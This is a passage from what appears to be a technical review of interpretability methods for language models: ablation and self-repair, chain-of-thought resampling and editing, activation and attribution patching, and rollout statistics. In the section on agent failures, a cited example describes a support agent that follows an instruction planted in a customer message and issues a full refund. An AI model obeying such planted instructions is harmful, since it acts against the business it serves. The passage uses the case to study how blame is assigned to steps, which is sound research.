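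Another source of this compensation is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often account for much of this effect, but the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

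The ablation result still correctly measures how much worse the model does without the head, but it doesn't measure how much the head contributes when it is working. Rushing and Nanda think that most of the important components will still stand out in a search for circuits, because a few have far larger effects than the rest and self-repair is usually incomplete. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

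### Finding the backups

Ablating one component at a time can't reveal a backup that does nothing until another component fails. Gong and colleagues proved that, in the intact model, such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers in place and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grew.

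This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the backups compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The method requires researchers to know which primary components to remove. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the ranking then no longer found these backups.

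In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, and that ablation only removes the signal they were counteracting. On this account, the compensation is present before the ablation, whereas the term "self-repair" suggests a reaction to a failure.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda=0$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$), and measured what each later component contributed to the right answer:

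$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

The constant $b$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the coupling. If $b=0.5$ and $\gamma=-1.5$, the component lowers the right answer's score by 1 in normal operation and raises it by 0.5 once the signal is neutral. The component then looks like a backup that has switched on, although its rule hasn't changed.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the test could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

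This fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. But three of the ten heads didn't follow the rule, and the main tests covered one task with a one-word answer. Even if the account is right, ablating one component understates its contribution. The account also implies that zero, mean and resample ablation can reveal different amounts of compensation in the same component, because they change the signal by different amounts.

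### How reasoning models recover from altered steps

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the reasoning of nine models at five points, altered it and let the same model continue from the altered text eight times. Most alterations affected only the last step before the cut. Some were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact.

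In most cases, the models still solved nearly all the problems in more than half of the continuations. The smallest model recovered least well, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. Every model had already solved these problems (600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic), so a model could often recover by solving the problem again. Models may recover much less reliably on problems they can barely solve.

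The alterations also made QwQ-32B's reasoning longer, by 167% for the Wikipedia paragraph and 16% for a wrong step. A score based only on the final answer wouldn't measure this increase.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right." In unaltered reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers paraphrased all the reasoning before the cut, the share fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other alteration.

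Adding "Wait" after each alteration to the logic problems also tested the effect of doubt directly. It raised the share of problems with mostly correct answers by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated line of reasoning had interrupted the model early on, but by only 0.9 points after an early wrong step. Prompting doubt therefore helps a model that has lost track of the question, but the models seem to deal with a wrong step just as well without it.

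A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the error in the reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of cases on these problems and 82% on harder ones. A search for phrases like "I made a mistake" would therefore find most recoveries in some models and very few in others.

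*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes continuations that silently bypass an error, correct it or carry it through to a wrong answer. Models corrected the error in 27% of cases. The paper concludes that if altering the written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, that reasoning didn't determine it. That conclusion is too strong when the model corrects the error, because the correction is part of the written reasoning and may be why the answer didn't change.

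How well a model recovers also depends on its training and ability. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four smaller models trained to follow instructions, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. Von Recum and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue altered reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it gave mostly correct answers on 97% of the problems, compared with 65% when the small model continued the same reasoning. The same wrong step can look harmless in one model and decisive in another, because the score includes the model's ability to recover.

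### Which step caused an agent's failure?

Resampling can also attribute a harmful outcome to the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to give the refund.

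Shah's method tests a step by keeping everything before it, then repeatedly resampling that step and letting the agent continue. It compares how often the new runs end badly with the original run, which ended badly. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 30% of the new runs, and always issues the refund once it has decided to.

| Step redrawn | Refunds | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | 70 points |
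| Deciding to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision, so the lookup seems as important as the decision. Shah therefore uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, picking the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, the last point at which redrawing could have prevented the refund.

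The problem arises from comparing every step with the original outcome. The advantage measure used by Du and colleagues instead compares the outcomes just before and just after each step. The refund rate is 30% before and after the lookup, so the lookup gets no credit. The decision raises the rate to 100%, so it gets all the credit.

The result of the point-of-commitment rule also depends on the number of rollouts. If a late step has a real but tiny effect, the rule will select an earlier step when there are too few rollouts to detect that effect. With enough rollouts, it will select the late step, even if nearly all the change happened earlier. Reporting the size of the change at each step alongside the rule's result would show readers when this has happened.

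### Sharing the blame between steps

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah built an artificial three-step process in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both fail. The third step has no influence. The first two each fail 30% of the time when redrawn, and both failed in the original run.

| Steps kept as they happened | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
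| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Shah's single-step test redraws the first step and everything after it, which lowers the probability from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing from the second step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although the two failures together raised the probability by only 0.91. Advantage avoids this double counting but gives the first step 0.21 and the second 0.70, even though they play identical roles. The second gets more credit only because it comes after the first has already failed.

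The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes this dependence on order. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in the set $S$ stay as they happened and the agent redraws the rest. One adds the steps to $S$ one at a time, records how much each raises $v$, and averages over all possible orders. In this example, a step raises the probability by 0.21 if it comes before the other and by 0.70 if it comes after, so each gets

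$$\phi=\tfrac12(0.21+0.70)=0.455$$

Using random orders, Shah's program estimated the values of the three steps at 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The total was 0.909, close to the exact 0.91.

The test shows that the program calculates Shapley values correctly when the answer is known, but it provides little evidence about real agents, whose steps depend on one another. To find the value of a late step, the program must sometimes keep that step while redrawing earlier ones. It might then keep a refund for an order that the agent never looked up in the new run. This combination is off-policy, so the agent's reaction to it may do little to explain why the original run failed.

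*SkillShapley* (2026) uses Shapley values on real benchmark tasks to score the blocks of instructions an agent receives, rather than the steps it takes. Removing the blocks with the highest values made performance fall faster than removing those chosen by simpler methods. Instructions are easier to score this way than steps because they are all in place before the agent starts, so removing one doesn't contradict something the agent has already done.

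Shapley values can also be the same whether a failure required two mistakes or only one of them. Suppose two steps went wrong in a run, and neither would go wrong if redrawn. Each step has a value of 0.5 if the failure required both mistakes, and also if either was enough. But a developer could prevent the failure by fixing one step in the first case and would have to fix both in the second. The failure probabilities for each combination of kept steps distinguish the two cases, because keeping only one mistake never causes the failure in the first and always causes it in the second.

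## Do the methods agree when applied to the same reasoning?

The methods agree only loosely about which parts of a chain of thought matter. Few studies have applied two of them to the same text, and those studies compared methods that measure different effects. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues scored the same 20 responses to mathematics problems in several ways, including resampling and attention suppression, which hides a sentence from every attention head. They also used a score that needs no intervention. For each head, they averaged the attention that a sentence gets from sentences at least four places later. They call heads that concentrate this attention on a few sentences "receiver heads" and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

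How strongly a head concentrates its attention is fairly stable across problems. Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although randomly chosen heads reached 0.45.

The table shows how well the scores agreed. Resampling here measures a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the answer.

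| Scores compared | Average rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |

Suppression and resampling scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 responses, so the two methods do detect something in common, but their agreement is weak. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the methods agree on which of two links is stronger about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.34 would raise this to about 62%.

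The two methods should disagree somewhat because suppression measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. Resampling a plan, for example, also changes the calculations that follow from it, while suppression leaves them in place. Neighbouring sentences have fewer steps between them, so the two effects should differ less, and the correlation between the methods is higher there.

Random variation between rollouts also lowers the correlations, but probably not enough to explain why they are so low. Even if half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, a method that measured exactly the same thing would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with them.

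A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score too. A later sentence competes for attention with more of the sentences before it, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences.

Receiver heads and resampling both rank planning and uncertainty management above computation. They disagree about self-checking, which gets a lot of attention from receiver heads but has low counterfactual importance.

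To see whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues ablated them on 32 problems. Ablating the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, over a quarter of the model's heads, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. Ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37%. With 256 heads, the gap was smaller, with accuracy at 49% for the high-kurtosis heads and 53% for the others. The experiment shows that these heads contribute more than others, but not that the sentences they attend to determine the answer.

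Other researchers already use receiver heads as a substitute for resampling. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which is about making reasoning less useful for training rival models, selects its "thought anchors" from receiver-head attention alone. Given a correlation of 0.22 between the two methods, resampling would probably have selected different sentences in many cases.

### The base-16 problem

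Bogdan and colleagues applied all their methods to the response mentioned earlier, in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

The model first reaches a wrong answer, 20, in sentence 8 (numbering sentences from zero) and questions it in sentence 12. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the number of binary digits from that. In the resampling results, the chance of a correct final answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the response.

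Forced answering misses this sentence, as it tends to miss plans, because the model hasn't yet calculated anything that points to 19.

Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentence 13 and list five sentences that the model wrote in its place. The two that led to the correct answer both proposed converting the number, one explicitly to decimal. One of the three that led to a wrong answer was "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110", which keeps the misleading zero. Sentence 13 therefore scores highly partly because the model's usual alternatives are poor.

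Receiver heads divide the response into blocks: setting up the conversion, calculating 419,430, finding 19 digits, noticing the conflict with 20, and checking the work. Attention suppression links the doubt in sentence 12 directly to sentence 43, where the model gets 19 instead of 20, and to sentence 66, where it suggests that leading zeros don't count. Sentence 13 isn't among the links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight. This doesn't mean the methods contradict each other, because suppression misses influence that passes through the calculation in between.

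They describe the response as a self-correction, in which the model proposes an answer, finds a discrepancy and resolves it. The transcript is less orderly than that, because the question of which answer is correct is still open five sentences after the remark about leading zeros. Resampling produces the correct answer every time only after sentence 73. The description is also an interpretation of one response, and it was not tested in a further experiment.

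### Editing and patching the same step

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching on the same reasoning steps. Two small Qwen3 models received lists of facts about made-up names and answered questions that required two to six lookups.

For example, the list might include these facts:

- The owner of Blick is Dax.
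- The teacher of Dax is Wug.
- The teacher of Fep is Zorn.

When asked who teaches Blick's owner, the model should write "Dax" as its first step and answer "Wug". If that step changes to "Fep" and the model relies on it, the answer should change to "Zorn".

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted an intervention as successful only if the answer changed to this predicted name. This flip-to-target criterion is stricter than checking whether the answer got worse, because almost any damage to the model can make an answer worse. To patch a step, they ran the model on a list with one fact changed, saved the residual stream where it wrote "Fep", and inserted it where the original run had "Dax". To edit a step, they replaced the name in the text. In both cases, the model then continued from the changed step.

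The table shows how often the answer changed to the predicted name in the 224 of 250 runs in which Qwen3-4B had answered correctly in the required format.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Editing the name in the step | 88.2% |
| Patching the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patching the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patching the same activations into a random position | 11.3% |
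| Patching after the answer | 0% |

In another control, patching in a name from an unrelated problem led the model to answer with that name in only 1–15% of cases. Patching the step worked in early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information about the name had already reached later tokens.

On matched steps, editing succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often than patching. Only the edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching succeeded 54.8% of the time, and editing led by 9.9 points on matched steps. Patching's success rate on this model fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

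### Does text editing overstate faithfulness?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning determines the answer, and that its scores are upper bounds. But their results would be just as likely if patching sometimes failed to transfer the whole step.

A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the text, so attention heads in the first eight layers can still read activations computed from "Dax", while later layers read those for "Fep". An edit removes "Dax" from the step entirely. A model that relied completely on the written step could therefore follow every edit but not every patch. Patches were also incomplete when the two names had different numbers of tokens, because the researchers then had to truncate the longer one.

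The controls support the same conclusion. Patching the original fact in the prompt should change the answer almost every time, since the model can't find the name without that fact, but it changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Patching the step changed the answer 93% as often as that (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give 96%, which doesn't match their other figures). If 83% is about the most that patching can achieve here, much of the gap comes from the technique.

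The results by difficulty also fit this explanation. The gap between the methods was 20.2 points with two lookups and 6.6 with six. Patching succeeded 75–79% of the time at every length, so the gap must have narrowed because editing succeeded less often with more lookups. A technical limit on patching would likely produce a roughly constant failure rate.

Editing could still overstate faithfulness in another way. A model might normally get the answer directly from the facts in the prompt, yet use the altered name when it appears in an edited step. The edit would then show that the text can control the answer, but not that it did so in the original run. The same objection applies to patching, which also inserts a name the model was unlikely to write. Resampling would avoid this problem but would seldom produce a wrong name to test.

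In another experiment, patching had a larger effect than editing. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave 256 three-digit additions to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning in a standard format such as "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644". They edited a number going into the second sum, for instance changing 604 to 704, and checked whether the model then wrote 744 or kept 644. The model followed the edited text in only 21.1% of cases. It usually followed the same change when they made it by patching a layer between 5 and 19.

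Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and that attention then shifts away from the altered number. A patch in the middle layers comes too late to trigger this shift. To test this, they took attention weights from unaltered runs on 20 other problems and imposed them on the edited runs. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With attention weights from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the weights alone doesn't make a model follow edits.

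A wrong sum is easy to detect from the numbers beside it, whereas detecting a wrong name requires searching a list of made-up facts. This may be why editing gave a higher figure than patching in one study and a lower figure in the other, although the studies also used different models, and Kang and colleagues scored the next number instead of the final answer.

The task can matter more than the choice between these methods. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited checklists, queries and program traces that models had written before their answers. Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the edited text in 78% of 178 fact-checking examples but only 22% of 788 programming examples. That difference is about five times the gap between editing and patching in the lookup study. Part of it reflects how hard it is to work out an answer from the edited text, since models followed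 edits much more reliably when they could use an external tool for that calculation.

### Other studies that patch reasoning

Patching studies also disagree with each other. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell ($\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}$) and compared this with the fall after patching random other tokens ($\Delta_{\text{control}}$). Apart from adjustments for very small effects, their score is

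$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reasoning}}-\Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}+\Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

Patching Qwen3-4B's written steps changed 76.9% of answers in the lookup task, but the model scored 0.0000 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The plots for this experiment cover only 20 questions per model, and the model may not need written reasoning for such questions. The score is also zero if patching other tokens does as much damage as patching the reasoning, so patching the reasoning may still have had an effect.

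Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that patching a late layer can miss reasoning that the model has already processed in earlier layers. This can't fully explain why Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer. Two of the eleven models, from different families, have identical results in every column of the published table, which suggests a copying error.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used a more lenient test. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They copied the activation of one reasoning token into a run that was meant to answer without reasoning, and repeated this for every token and about half the layers. A problem counted as solved if at least one of these patches produced the right answer. By this measure, the models solved 99.5% and 99.7% of the problems,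 compared with 9% and 20% when they answered directly without a patch.

A 200-token chain of thought allows about 3,200 such patches in a model with 32 layers, so requiring only one success is a lenient test. Individual patches succeeded about 20–34% of the time, depending on the model and the depth of the layer. When the researchers replaced the activations in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer. Many successful patches also made the model write out its reasoning after all. These patches may have restarted the reasoning without carrying the solution, which would also explain why patches from early tokens succeeded most often.

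A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), averages the activations that worked for each question and subtracts the average of those that failed. Adding the resulting direction produced correct answers to most questions that the model had got wrong both with and without reasoning. But sorting the activations requires knowing the right answer, so this doesn't show that the model could have found the solution unaided.

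Single components can also look unimportant when their joint effect is large. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) patched attention heads in a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 32 word problems. Patching one head at a time hardly moved the output towards what the model produced with reasoning, but patching a selected set together did. Zeroing one such set lowered accuracy with reasoning from 66% to 0%, while zeroing random heads lowered it to 38%. However, zeroing heads selected by the same measure for their response to random activations lowered it to 12.5%, so the procedure may partly pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

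Activations can also carry an influence that isn't visible in the sentences. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge ethical dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. They kept each response fixed and looked for the activations through which the suggestion changed the next-token probabilities. A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the question's tokens and through filler such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Editing the meaning of a reasoning sentence could leave this part intact.

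### Resampling and activation patching

No published study appears to have compared on-policy resampling with activation patching on the same reasoning steps. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes the nearest comparison, using steering instead of patching. They used resampling to measure the outcome distribution at each token for four questions on which Llama-3.2 3B Instruct was unsure. They then tried to push the model towards a chosen answer by adding a fixed vector to its activations from each token onward.

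One of the four questions asked for the profit or loss on a book. Steering the model towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, often worked before it wrote the word "loss" but almost never afterwards. Resampling showed that the probability of the correct answer dropped suddenly at the same word. Across positions in the text, the success of steering correlated with that probability (0.57 for this question and 0.64 on average for all four).

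These figures are higher than those for attention suppression, but they measure a different kind of agreement. Both methods identify similar points at which an answer becomes hard to change, but they may not attribute this to the same steps. Neighbouring positions also share almost all their text, so each correlation depends on a few large shifts rather than hundreds of independent observations.

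A direct comparison would start with a sentence that the model, when resampled, sometimes replaces with one that has a materially different meaning. Researchers could measure the replacement's effect by generating continuations from it, then patch its activations into the original sentence and generate continuations from there. Matching the tokens would be difficult because the two sentences would rarely be the same length.

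## What does each method cost?

Resampling every sentence of a long response takes about 50 times as many tokens as deleting each sentence and rescoring the rest, and each token costs more. Activation patching takes from a few thousand to several million forward passes, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model and the text.

### The cost for one response

The average response in the main experiments of Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Suppose a researcher draws 100 rollouts from the start of each sentence, and each rollout is about as long as the text it replaces. The average rollout is then half the length of the response, so the 14,400 rollouts contain

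$$144\times100\times\frac{4{,}208}{2}\approx30\text{ million tokens}$$

The number of tokens needed for resampling grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more sentences to resample and each rollout is longer. A response ten times as long would take about 3 billion tokens.

Deleting each sentence in turn takes 144 forward passes, which score about 0.6 million tokens and generate none. The model in these experiments has 1,920 attention heads, so patching them one at a time takes 1,920 passes. The table assumes each patch covers the head's output at every token of the response. It also includes attribution patching, an approximation explained below.

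| Method | Runs | Tokens generated | Tokens processed in full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 100 rollouts per sentence | 14,400 rollouts | 30 million | Few, if the program stores its work on the shared text |
| Forced answering, 100 answers of 10 tokens per sentence | 14,400 answers | 0.14 million | Few, for the same reason |
| Deleting each sentence | 144 passes | None | 0.6 million |
| Patching each head | 1,920 passes | None | 8.1 million |
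| Attribution patching, all heads | 3 passes | None | 0.01 million |

Patching takes much less compute on short prompts. For a 20-token sentence about John and Mary, the 1,920 passes process fewer than 40,000 tokens. But patching each head separately at each sentence of the long response would take 276,480 passes, and patching at each token would take 8.1 million.

These passes measure only the effect on the next token. To find the effect on the final answer, the researcher has to generate rollouts after each patch. Drawing 100 rollouts per head from halfway through the response would take about 400 million tokens, far more than resampling every sentence.

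### Why generating costs more than scoring

Wei and colleagues point out that generating text costs more than scoring it. Scoring takes one pass for the whole text, but generation produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token.

Generating each token with a 14-billion-parameter model that uses two bytes per weight requires reading 28 gigabytes of weights. A chip that reads 2 terabytes per second does this in 14 milliseconds, so generating 4,208 tokens takes about a minute. Scoring the same tokens requires reading the weights only once, and the arithmetic takes about 0.4 seconds at 300 trillion operations per second.

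Running 100 rollouts in parallel narrows this gap, because the chip reads the weights once to produce 100 tokens. But it must also read the stored results for each rollout's earlier text, so generating still takes longer per token. At a combined 2,000 tokens per second, one chip generates 30 million tokens in about four hours.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every possible patch between two prompts from just three passes. The model makes a forward pass on each prompt, then a backward pass on the prompt whose run the researcher wants to patch. The backward pass starts from the output score and works back through the layers, calculating how fast the score changes as each activation changes. This rate is called the gradient. The estimate multiplies it by the change that the patch would make:

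$$\text{estimated effect}=\big(a(x')-a(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation in the run to be patched and $a(x')$ is its replacement from the other prompt. If patching would raise an activation from 2 to 5, and the score rises by 0.1 per unit of activation at 2, the estimated effect is 0.3.

A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, no matter how many components the model has. Separately patching each of the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár and colleagues counted for one prompt would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

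The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two values. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate can miss an important component.

Attribution patching can greatly underestimate a patch's effect on attention. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to score each earlier token, then turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1. If only one score $s$ varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch lowers $s$ from 6 to −1. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.73. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at 6, about 0.0025, by the change in $s$. It therefore predicts a drop of only 0.017, about 42 times too small.

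The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights after each change to a query or key and uses the linear approximation only for the later steps. Across all heads, this recalculation adds less computation than two forward passes.

Estimates can also go wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates that effect as −1.98 and the total as 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

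AtP* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 2.0. In a model with 48 layers, this value raises the average from 0.02 to about 0.06. The component moves up the ranking, although its estimate is still too low. The 48 extra backward passes take about as much compute as 96 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues found that this repair helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

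Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose which components to actually patch, starting with the highest-ranked. Patching them shows which ones the approximation overrated, but it can't reveal important components that ranked too low to be checked. To limit that risk, the researchers patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

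### How far to trust the approximation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from curvature right next to the patched component. The attention repair in AtP* corrects only that nearby curvature, though they didn't test AtP*.

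They propose a correction based on how quickly the gradient itself changes:

$$\text{corrected effect}=\text{estimated effect}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$, the Hessian, contains the rates at which the gradient changes. If the score is $a^2$ and the patch raises $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 4. The correction adds the missing 4.

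On the task of choosing between two names, the correction lowered the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%, but on factual questions it lowered the error only from 53% to 51%. In the smaller Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the name task from 22% to 47% because the patches were too large for the approximation. Splitting each patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

The correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes for each component. Patching a component directly takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error, so it seems the better choice for the doubtful components.

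Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to correct attribution patching's estimates. They patch a small, representative sample of components, find the median error of the estimates, and add it to the estimates for components they haven't patched. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 real patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The reduction was 14–18% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

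The sample of components has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction worsened the results in eight of nine settings. Both ways of allocating the budget already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so the correction is more useful for measuring many small effects than for finding the main components.

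Attribution patching may be accurate on one model but not on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

### How many rollouts are enough?

Patching the same activation twice gives the same result, but resampling gives a slightly different answer each time. If a share $p$ of all possible rollouts would be correct, the share in a sample of $n$ rollouts has a standard error of

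$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If half the rollouts are correct, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx0.139\ \text{for 50 rollouts},\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.098\ \text{for 100}$$

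The true share could therefore plausibly be from 36% to 64% with 50 rollouts, or from 40% to 60% with 100. A sentence's effect is the difference between two such shares, so its margin of error is $\sqrt2$ times as large.

| Rollouts at each point | Margin for one share | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±19.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
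| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±6.9 points |

If a sentence raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%, a standard significance test with 100 rollouts at each point would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. The margin of error is smaller when nearly all rollouts agree. If 90 of 100 rollouts are correct, the margin for that single percentage is ±5.9 points.

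Filtering increases the noise because it discards rollouts. Counterfactual importance keeps about half of them on average, and the stricter counterfactual++ score of Macar and colleagues keeps even fewer. If half of the replacements differ from the original sentence and its idea never returns in a fifth of those rollouts, only 10 out of 100 are usable, so getting 100 usable rollouts would take 1,000.

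### False positives across many sentences

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive for about one in 20 sentences that have no effect. If no sentence in a 144-sentence response had an effect, testing all of them would produce about seven false positives, and testing 20 such responses would produce about 144 false positives.

With 100 rollouts at each point and half the answers correct, the largest of these false effects in such a response would typically be about 20 percentage points. Neighbouring tests also share rollouts, so if one set happens to contain too many correct answers, the sentence before it seems to help and the sentence after it seems to do harm.

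One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 144 sentences, an effect would then have to reach about 25 points to count as significant, so the correction would miss many real effects. A researcher could instead use the first set of rollouts only to choose candidate sentences, then test those sentences with new rollouts. Drawing 400 new rollouts before and after each of the ten most promising sentences would take 8,000 rollouts. The new rollouts also give a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because the highest scores in the first set are probably partly due to luck.

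Even a real peak may matter less than it appears to. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from points within a response with starting again from the question, using the same total computation for both. Only 1 of 178 cases showed an advantage from continuing that a fresh start couldn't match. A sentence at a peak may still have helped that particular response, but the model could almost always have done as well by starting over.

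### Sharing rollouts between neighbouring positions

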